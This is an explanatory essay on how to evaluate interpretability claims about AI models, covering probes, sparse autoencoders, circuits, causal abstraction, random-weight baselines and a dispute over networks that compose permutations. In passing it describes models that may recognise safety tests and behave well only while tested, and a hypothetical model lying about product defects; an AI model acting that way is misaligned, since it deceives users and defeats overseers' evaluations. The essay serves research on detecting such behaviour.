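# Evaluating interpretability claims about AI models

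## What an interpretability claim is and how it can be wrong

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model, as opposed to what the model outputs. It is needed because developers don't write a neural network's weights by hand. They choose an architecture, a body of data and a training procedure, and the procedure then sets millions or billions of numerical weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that people decide how a model learns but not what it learns. An interpretability claim is a statement about what a model's internals represent or do, or about what a method can reveal of them.

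### The tools

When a language model processes a prompt, each layer turns one list of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. A component is any part of the model that researchers study, such as a neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text) or a direction in the space of activations. Early work often looked for neurons that each stood for one concept, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers now mostly look for features. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often spread over many neurons, that researchers take to stand for a concept.

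Most claims come from a handful of tools:

- A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations, for instance whether the model is about to refuse a request. It supports the claim that the information is there to be read.
- A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features drawn from a large learned set. People, or other models, then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The usual claim is that a given feature stands for a given concept.
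- A **circuit** is a set of connected components said to carry out a particular behaviour. Researchers look for circuits by ablation (replacing a component's activations with a neutral value) and by activation patching (copying activations from one input's run into another's). The claim is that these parts produce the behaviour.
- An **input-attribution map** scores each word or pixel by its influence on the output. It yields a claim about which inputs mattered, and leaves open what the model did with them.
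- A **text description of activations** comes from a language model that translates activations into prose; natural-language autoencoders are one recent version. Here the claim is that the prose is true of the activations.

Nearly all of this requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, rather than black-box access to only its inputs and outputs. Black-box testing is fast and takes few resources, and Barez and colleagues regard it as essential for screening. But two models can give the same answers through different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut, and black-box tests can't distinguish them on inputs where their answers agree.

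### What a claim asserts

The most modest claim is that some information is present in a model's activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse. This shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier in the model could be causing both the activations and the refusal.

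To show that a component causes a behaviour, researchers have to change the component and see the behaviour change. Probe accuracy, however high, can't replace this test. The result covers only the conditions tested. If editing a layer makes the model refuse one set of prompts, the edit may still fail on a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get round refusals.

A claim about a mechanism is stronger still. "This is the refusal circuit" implies that the model normally relies on that circuit and that no other circuit would explain the behaviour equally well. If editing a component switches refusal on, that component is what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle. Other routes through the model may produce refusal just as well, so evidence for a mechanism also has to rule out these alternatives.

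The next kind of claim is that a method works on models nobody has yet studied. The sample size for this claim is the number of models tested, so a thousand successful experiments on one network count as one case. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that steers one model may not transfer to another.

The hardest claim to support is the negative one, that people examined a model and found nothing bad. Finding a hidden aim shows that it exists, but finding none is informative only if the method transfers to the new model and would have caught such an aim wherever it sat and whichever inputs brought it out. Barez and colleagues count verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that call for looking inside a model, since behavioural tests can only confirm presence. They also report that internal analyses often find one pathway and miss others, so looking inside can also fail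 to verify absence.

Researchers can easily drift from a weaker claim to a stronger one. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method behind them allowed. Most papers never state exactly what quantity they are estimating, so the annotators inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely. Because the study measures wording, it does not show that half the findings are false.

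### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it matches the computation the model performs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two, and they invented a system to illustrate the problem. The system highlights input words as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights, by design, misrepresent the model's reasoning.

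An explanation can help its users and still be untrue. Jacovi and Goldberg rejected human judgement altogether as a test of faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They worried about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful account of how the model reached it.

It is less clear what should replace human judgement. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers use proxies, such as deleting the words an explanation marks as important and checking whether the answer changes. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that anyone would find a perfectly faithful explanation,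 since explanations simplify and so leave something out. They called for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, which seems right, though someone must still decide how much is enough for a given use.

### Two accounts of the same small network

Two peer-reviewed papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning disagreed about what the same kind of small neural network does. Each team trained networks to take two reorderings of five objects and give their product, the single reordering that results from doing one after the other. Interpretability researchers rarely get an easier subject. The network has one hidden layer, and the mathematics of permutations is very well understood. Five objects can be reordered in only 120 ways, which mathematicians collectively call S5, so there are just 14,400 possible input pairs.

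Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that a network trained to compose permutations does so by multiplying matrices. The matrices come from a representation in the mathematical sense, which assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each permutation g so that multiplying matrices matches composing permutations: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them in the hidden layer to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, as it is when c = ab.

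The evidence for the theory was substantial. Two patterns it predicted explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. Of the 120 dimensions the input weights could have occupied, they occupied only the 17 that the theory predicts. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the product matrices from the hidden activations almost exactly. When they ablated the part of the activations that corresponded to ρ(ab) in the main representation, the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Ablating the parts that the theory treats as noise did not raise the loss.

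Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication beyond a simple one-dimensional case. Instead, they saw the network work by elimination. The simplest example of a coset is the set of all permutations that send a given object to a given place. For nearly every neuron, the contribution from each input was almost constant across each coset of some subgroup. In their worked example, the two contributions cancel if and only if the product sends object 1 to place 5, so if the neuron fires, the product does not send 1 to 5. Twenty-five facts of this sort are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

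Stander and colleagues also ran experiments on 128 networks. Removing the neurons that did not fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while flipping both left it at 100%, as the coset account predicts. The hidden layer uses ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The networks improved when the researchers replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which they thought would be very strange if the matrix account were correct.

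None of this settled the matter, partly because the two theories identify many of the same weights, and ablating those weights would damage a network of either kind. Stander and colleagues proved that a network counting shared cosets would produce the same kind of correlation in its output scores that Chughtai and colleagues had offered as evidence for the matrix theory.

The deliberate interventions were no more decisive, although they appeared to be. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated them on a network that adds numbers modulo 53 and got similar results. That network cannot be using the coset method, because 53 is prime and the group therefore has no non-trivial subgroups. The surprising absolute-value result also recurred, because ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2 and the x terms cancel in the sum over neurons.

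Wu and colleagues then found structure that both teams had missed. The representation matrices permute a small, fixed set of vectors. For the main representation of S5, there are five such vectors, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of them, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. A neuron with this structure draws on a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Wu and colleagues also proved that any function with both properties has this structure. Both teams had therefore described real properties of individual neurons, but neither had explained how the neurons combine to produce the answer. The new account also explained why networks learn this representation much more often than another of the same dimension, which needs at least ten vectors and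 hence 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested whether each explanation could be used to guarantee the network's accuracy without checking every input. They used the explanation to build an idealised network, calculated the margin by which it scores the right answer above the others, and bounded how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. The real network must be right wherever the margin exceeds the bound. Across 100 networks, the accuracy guaranteed using the coset explanation was always 0%. Using the new explanation, it was nearly 100% for about half of the networks, and the calculation took roughly a third of the time needed to check every input. The new explanation gave no guarantee for the rest, and inspection showed that many of those networks departed from it.

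A failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because turning an informal account into a proof involves choices that may be too pessimistic. They claim to understand roughly half of the networks they examined. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later supported part of the explanation by proving that each neuron settles on a single representation, together with its complex conjugate. The proof covers networks that train on the complete table of products and square their inputs, whereas the networks Wu and colleagues examined use ReLU.

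### Why it matters before a release

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this dispute to argue that interpretability research needs a system of auditing, and they attribute the conflict to inconsistent methods. That explanation seems only half right, since Stander and colleagues had copied the task and the architecture. Neither team had a test that would give different results depending on which account was true. Lan and colleagues are harder to dispute on their larger worry that people who must decide whether to use AI in medicine or autonomous vehicles have no standard way to tell which interpretability claims to trust.

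Developers face a version of that decision, because they now cite interpretability findings when they assess models before release. They have reason to look inside a model because it may recognise a safety test and behave well only while the test lasts, which Barez and colleagues say is often hard to detect from outputs alone. Stander and colleagues said their own work was feasible because they had every possible input, a small model, and a task that mathematicians already understood. An assessor of a large language model has none of these, and often needs to support the claim that a search found no hidden aim. If the search could not have found one, the developer may release the model based on a result that carries almost no information.

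## Stating the claim so that evidence could refute it

Neither team in the permutation dispute had a test that could distinguish the two accounts. Researchers waste the least work if they notice such a gap before running any experiments. For example, hardly any result could refute the claim that "the model has a deception feature". If the feature doesn't activate during a lie, defenders of the claim can reply that this was another kind of lie. If it activates on an honest answer, they can reply that the model came close to lying.

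### From a slogan to a testable claim

Testing that sentence requires first naming the model, the layer, the inputs and the behaviour. The model has to be one particular checkpoint, since further training may change what a feature does. In an invented example, the feature is number 4,127 in a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 20. "Deception" is too vague to serve as the behaviour, because two people scoring transcripts would disagree about it too often. A workable substitute is that the model gives a false answer to a question it answers correctly when it has nothing to gain from lying. The inputs could be sales conversations in which the model plays the seller and the buyer asks about a defect mentioned in the model's instructions. This claim covers much less than the word "deception" does, but someone can check it.

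The claim also needs to name the change that researchers will make to the model. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compressed one layer of a small digit classifier to half its 512 units, then tested whether the compressed version still agreed with the original after replacing the values of some units in both with values from another image. The two agreed 98% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 56% when the chance was 50%. Whether "the compressed network behaves like the original" is true therefore depends on the swap probability, which a careless write-up would leave out.

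A claim about the feature can be correlational, causal or counterfactual. The correlational claim is that the feature is more active when the seller's answer is false. The causal claim is that setting the feature to zero makes false answers rarer. Joshi and colleagues add the counterfactual claim that, in a particular conversation, the model would have told the truth if the feature had been at zero. An average effect over 500 conversations doesn't establish this for any one of them, so someone investigating a particular incident needs more evidence than someone estimating a rate. Turning the feature up until the model lies would show only that the feature can be used to control the model's behavior. The feature may mix several concepts, or cause lying through a process the model never uses on its own.

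Suppose the claim is that the feature causes lying, and the planned test is to zero the feature. A drop in false answers supports this conclusion only under certain assumptions, which belong in the write-up. The false answers in these conversations must be lies and not mistakes. Zeroing the feature must not damage the model generally, because a model too impaired to play a seller would also lie less. The edit also must not activate a pathway that is normally idle. The stronger claim that the model needs this feature to lie also assumes that no other part of the model can do the same job. If false answers don't drop, concluding that the feature doesn't cause lying requires assuming that the model isn't still lying by using a copy of the information stored elsewhere.

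Last, the researcher writes down what would sink the claim. The finished version might read:

> Setting feature 4,127 at layer 20 of this checkpoint to zero throughout the answer lowers the rate of false answers about known defects by at least 20 percentage points in 500 sales conversations that played no part in finding the feature. It lowers the rate of false statements in user-requested fiction by less than 5 points and accuracy on ordinary factual questions by less than 2 points.

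The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but nobody can change them after seeing the results. A cut of 8 points would refute the claim. So would a large cut in the fiction, which would suggest that the feature represents making things up in general. Even if the claim passes every test, some rival hypotheses would remain possible. For example, a feature for playing a salesperson could produce the same numbers. Joshi and colleagues use the term equivalence class for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't distinguish. Listing the hypotheses in the class shows what to test next, which here would be lies outside sales, such as hiding a mistake from a supervisor.

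### Falsifiable, reproducible, predictive

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask that claims be reproducible and predictive as well as falsifiable. They call a claim falsifiable if a targeted test could in principle prove it wrong. It is reproducible if repeated runs find the same mechanism and the interpretation still holds on unfamiliar inputs. It is predictive if it specifies what the model will do in conditions nobody has tried yet.

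Their main example is a model that translates English into Spanish and has to pick a gender for "the doctor". In the hypothetical training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and one neuron makes the model choose the masculine "el". That neuron could stand for "doctor", meaning the model infers gender from profession, or for "male", meaning the model only expresses a gender already given in the sentence. Every training example fits both readings. To test them, a researcher has to find inputs for which they predict different outputs, such as a sentence about a female doctor, and state those predictions beforehand. The problem also occurs outside toy data. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers identified on chat-formatted text and that failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

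They also rate four families of methods against the three criteria. One family, concept bottleneck models, learns to predict concepts that experts have labelled and then bases its output on those predictions.

| Method family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
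| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family of methods meets all three criteria. Lee and colleagues give no scoring rule, so the ratings are a judgement, and at least one looks too favourable. Probes get a "yes" for reproducibility, although Joshi and colleagues cite work in which probes failed when the inputs changed. It may also be a mistake to rate methods rather than individual claims. The claim about feature 4,127 is falsifiable, even if the average claim from a sparse autoencoder is not.

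### Validation is not identification

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that researchers rarely state the assumptions their causal claims need. Its slogan is "validation is not identification". A validation metric measures what changed when researchers intervened on the model. Identification is the argument that this change is evidence for the proposed mechanism rather than another one, and it always depends on assumptions.

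If researchers patch some attention heads and the output shifts, they have shown that those heads can affect the output, but the effect may have travelled through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. Steering with an autoencoder feature shows that the feature matters to the behaviour, but not whether it is a natural unit of the model's computation. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one, which casts doubt on the assumption that autoencoders recover the model's own units.

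Their remedy is a disclosure norm that they borrow from econometrics, where readers expect a paper to state up front what its causal claim assumes. It has five parts:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or an association.
2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy, meaning the reasoning that leads from the data to the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section of their own, with the reasons and evidence for each.
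4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the key assumptions fail.

To see how far current practice is from this, Lin and Liu audited ten hand-picked papers on circuits, patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. One person did the coding. None of the papers had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some in passing. None included a falsifiability test, and three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five used a validation metric to support a causal claim without separating validation from identification, and three more did so with caveats. The two that separated them were both critiques of existing methods.

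Two coders then went through 30 papers, and the counts depended heavily on the coding rules. If disagreements were resolved in the paper's favour, 19 papers counted as having substituted validation for identification, and if they were resolved the other way, 26 did. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.43 on this question and 0.26 on how much each paper disclosed about its assumptions. A further re-coding of the same records agreed even less with the strict labels, with kappas of 0.25 and 0.08 respectively.

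A bigger problem with the 30 papers is that the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, and an abstract seldom reveals whether the paper has a section on assumptions. The "0 out of 30" that Lin and Liu treat as their robust finding therefore adds little to the "0 out of 10", for which the coder did search the main text. As they say, their case for disclosure doesn't depend on exact prevalence, and the larger audit by Joshi and colleagues points in the same direction. A more practical worry is that the new section would turn into boilerplate. Lin and Liu answer that reviewers should learn to tell substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones, so reviewers would still have to read each section and judge it.

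### A control that lacks the variable

Most claims about features assume that the effect depends on the particular variable in the claim. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard for testing this assumption. The researcher repeats the whole procedure with the identity of the variable removed, and credits the claim only with the effect beyond what this control produces.

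The experiments tested whether a model draws on the actual cause of its answer when explaining it. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models' explanations attributed the answer to the expert in 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. Because the cause was known, Eftekharizadeh could check whether the computation behind the explanation was sensitive to it.

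Three common kinds of evidence looked favourable at some stage and then failed their controls. A few components seemed to carry most of the cue's effect, but they recovered only 1.85 times as much of the effect on the explanation as matched random components did, short of the required 2. Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run moved the output by 0.194, but copying them from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the movement did not depend on the cue's content.

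The third kind of evidence was a direction in the activations that tracked which option the expert had named, with an R² of 0.95 on held-out questions in Llama-3.2-3B. Erasing it shifted the probabilities for the explanation's first word by only 0.28% as much as actually changing the cue did. This effect was tiny, but clearly above zero and clearly larger than the effect of a random direction with similar geometry. Eftekharizadeh then ran the same fitting procedure on scrambled cue labels, and the resulting direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect even though it carried no information about the cue.

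The pass criteria were set before anyone looked at the test data. Let θ be the effect of the real direction, θ₀ the effect of the control, and R = |θ₀|/|θ|. The 95% interval for θ had to exclude zero, the upper end of the interval for R had to fall below 0.5, and the interval for θ₀ had to lie within ±0.10, on a scale where 1 is the effect of really changing the cue. The last condition ruled out none of the comparisons, as expected given that the largest cue effect was 0.0028.

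Qwen3-1.7B showed no effect, and the effect in Qwen3-8B was about 0.01% of the natural effect. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one of two interventions, but the real direction had changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control and twelve times as much as the random one, so the size of the edit might explain the result. Even a clean pass would have been ambiguous, because changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass alongside these problems and did not change the rule. The failures support only "not established", since the explanation might draw on the cue through a route that nobody tested.

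The matching control for feature 4,127 is the feature that the same search would have picked with the labels "lie" and "honest" shuffled. If zeroing the control reduces false answers nearly as much as zeroing feature 4,127 does, the claim is doubtful, even if both reductions are large.

### When several explanations fit equally well

Two rival claims can both pass all of these tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the evidence is enough to determine its value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They used a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

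Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly on its own. Each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in 536 consistent ways on average. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the neurons so that intervening on the algorithm always had the same effect as intervening on the matching neurons. Both algorithms had such matches.

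As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not narrow them to one explanation. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may differ, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

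Some researchers take the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model, even if another would do as well. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one set of inputs carries over to others only if it rules out the explanations that would fail on those other inputs. That seems right for safety claims. If two circuits both reproduce the model's refusals on the test prompts, but the model relies on only one of them on a new jailbreak, an assessor needs to know which one.

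Matching an algorithm to a network in this way is called causal abstraction. Researchers change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the outputs still agree. A map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables determines which changes correspond. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved under fairly weak assumptions that if this map may be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to recover the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some setting that produces it. Roughly, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's answer itself and then set the activations to values that produce that answer.

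Such maps can also be learned. Sutter and colleagues took a simple algorithm for completing sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", and matched it to untrained language models with random weights. The match was perfect, even though these models can't do the task.

To make the claim refutable, researchers can limit the map beforehand, choosing a limit they can defend. They usually allow only linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks store concepts as directions. With linear maps, the match for a model with 410 million parameters improved roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps on this evidence but admit that they can't justify the preference formally. Testing the map on inputs unlike the ones used to fit it also helps. The flexible map failed when the training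 and test sentences had no names in common. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out a further restriction, which assigns each variable in the algorithm its own block of the network, because exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents a variable.

Restricting the map makes the claim testable because a restricted map can fail, but more than one explanation can still fit. The XOR network had 159 matches even when the algorithm's variables were tied to particular neurons, which is stricter than allowing any linear map.

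### Exploring first and testing afterwards

*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) says that exploratory work needs no advance plan, because it produces hypotheses for a later confirmatory study, and that the write-up should label which parts are exploratory and which are confirmatory. This is the standard answer to an objection many interpretability researchers will raise, that they don't know what they are looking for until they have looked. For example, nobody would have written the claim about feature 4,127 before browsing through the autoencoder.

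Within one project, Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into a set for developing methods, a set for freezing the remaining choices, and a test set to analyse once. Erasing the cue direction in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect on the second set, with an interval that excluded zero, but the effect disappeared on the test set. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis as pre-registered, exploratory, pilot, or post hoc with a reading rule written beforehand. It reports one pre-registered result as "unclear" because the gain of 6.4 points was below the threshold of 8.25. The plan for *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) listed results that would count as refutations, and two of the seven that were applicable occurred.

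*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) raises the worry that preregistration will become a badge of honour and steer students away from exploration. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) challenges the distinction between confirmatory and exploratory work, arguing that if "confirmatory" just means "preregistered", it is circular to say that preregistration adds credibility by marking out confirmatory work. This objection has some force. A claim about one feature among thousands gets its protection from data that played no part in choosing that feature, and a dated plan mainly proves to others that such data existed.

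Asiaee relaxes the demand further. Researchers declare the inputs, the interventions and the score, and may then check the results as often as they like, stop early, or concentrate on likely failures. The confidence intervals account for the repeated checking. Researchers weight each result by its probability under the declared sampling rule divided by its probability under the rule actually used, so that concentrating on likely failures doesn't distort the average. In GPT-2 Small, 102 prompts were enough to establish that a 13-head circuit restores at least 90% of the behaviour on average. Researchers who scan many circuits and report the best one still have to correct for the number scanned.

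The method estimates whatever quantity the researcher has declared, and Asiaee states that it can't show whether that quantity captures the mechanism. A researcher who applied the method with the unrestricted maps that Sutter and colleagues studied could certify, with full statistical rigour, that a network of random weights implements an algorithm.

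## Comparing the result with random and simple baselines

Sutter and colleagues showed the problem with unrestricted maps by trying them on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Researchers can test most interpretability methods in the same way. They rerun the whole analysis on a case where the claimed finding can't exist, or where something much simpler could produce the same result. If the result is about as good as before, it doesn't support the claim, because it would have appeared anyway.

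### Randomised weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, an early and influential example, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested input-attribution maps for image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another. Some methods' maps degraded, as they should when the classifier loses what it has learned. Others, including those from guided backpropagation, kept tracing the outline of the object, much as an edge detector would. These maps looked sensible because they followed the picture, but they revealed very little about what the classifier had learned. Inspecting maps more closely can't replace this test because, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying VXAI*, people can't tell whether an odd-looking heatmap is the fault of the model or the explanation.

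Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the trained model and on three random versions. The first was the model before training. The second replaced each trained weight matrix with random values of the same mean and variance. The third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens (words or pieces of words). As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so a repeated token produced a different input each time.

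Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 features per autoencoder and used each description to judge whether the highlighted words in a passage activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

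The features of the trained and random networks differed more than their scores did. In one random network, a feature responded to the word "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Features in the random networks mostly activated on one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, and some features activated on many different tokens while still fitting their descriptions.

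Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reasonably reply that a random network preserves structure from its inputs, so readable features there may be real features of the text and needn't discredit the features of a trained network. Heap and colleagues make a similar point with algebra. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of concepts, only a few of which are present at once, and D packs them into a shorter vector. Multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is another packed version of the same concepts, and an autoencoder might recover z from it just as well. The noise control fits this account, since the features stopped being readable once words lost their consistent vectors.

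The reply supports the features, but it doesn't make the readability score good evidence that the model learned a concept. Such evidence should look different if the model had learned nothing, and the score is often much the same for trained and random networks. The useful quantity is the difference between the two networks, and Heap and colleagues found one such difference in the spread over tokens. The reply may also be incomplete. In toy experiments, small random networks produced outputs with nearly as much apparent sparse structure from pure noise as from structured inputs, so some of the structure may come from the network itself.

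Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis did not correct for the number of places it tested. For a neural network, the test runs the same method on B random networks and counts the number k that score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is

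p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 is just enough for the usual 5% threshold.

The test compared BERT, an older language model, with 100 copies that had random weights. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is already in the token embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

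A trained network that beats its random copies has learned something relevant to the measure, but the test doesn't identify what. The choice of random network also matters. Heap and colleagues found that untrained Pythia models differed more from the trained ones than re-randomised models did, which they suspect is because training changes the overall size of the weights. A trained network could therefore beat an untrained one just because their weights differ in size, so a random copy whose weights match the trained network's in overall size is the better baseline.

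### Control labels

A probe is itself trained, so it may succeed by learning the answers on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving probes a task that the model can't have learned. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising each word's tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels.

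Suppose a probe scores 97% on the real labels and 71% on the control labels. Its selectivity is 97 − 71 = 26 points. A larger probe that scores 97% and 93% has a selectivity of only 4 points, so it could have reached nearly all of its accuracy on the real labels by memorising which tag goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang found that in ELMo, a language model, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second, but much less selective.

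Low selectivity is a fault in the probe. The activations may still contain the information, so the next step is to try a simpler probe. High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the model computed the property or passed it along from the input, or whether the model ever uses it. A claim that rests on a probe needs both control labels, to test the probe, and randomised weights, to test the model.

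### Random directions and features

Attribution maps for images rank pixels by importance. One way to test a map is to delete the top-ranked pixels and see whether the classifier's accuracy falls, but it might fall only because the classifier was not trained on images with missing pixels. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) therefore retrained the classifier on the modified images before measuring accuracy. Several popular methods then did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. Because the retrained classifier is not the one the map described, this result is better evidence about which pixels are informative than about which ones the original classifier used.

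Researchers can also compare sparse autoencoders with random baselines. An autoencoder has an encoder, which sets how active each feature is on a given input, and a decoder, which stores a direction for each feature and adds up the active ones to rebuild the activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three versions that were limited in what they could learn. The first kept its decoder directions fixed at random values. The second let the directions change, but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles). The third kept the encoder's weights random, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature.

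These scores are averages over three seeds for one type of autoencoder, with 73,728 features, on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature picks out a concept such as a text's sentiment. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether swapping feature values changes one fact about a subject without changing others.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
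|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder nearly fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline matched the trained autoencoders on all three measures. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

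The nearly fixed decoder can also change more than it seems. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. But this objection has limited force, because when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which cuts the 0.6 to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing accuracy to 0.64.

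So training does help, but an autoencoder can get most of these scores without finding good directions. The same is true of readability, where the version with a nearly fixed decoder scored 0.88 against 0.90. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new autoencoder train all three baselines on the same data, use several seeds, and report the gap on each measure separately rather than a single pass or fail.

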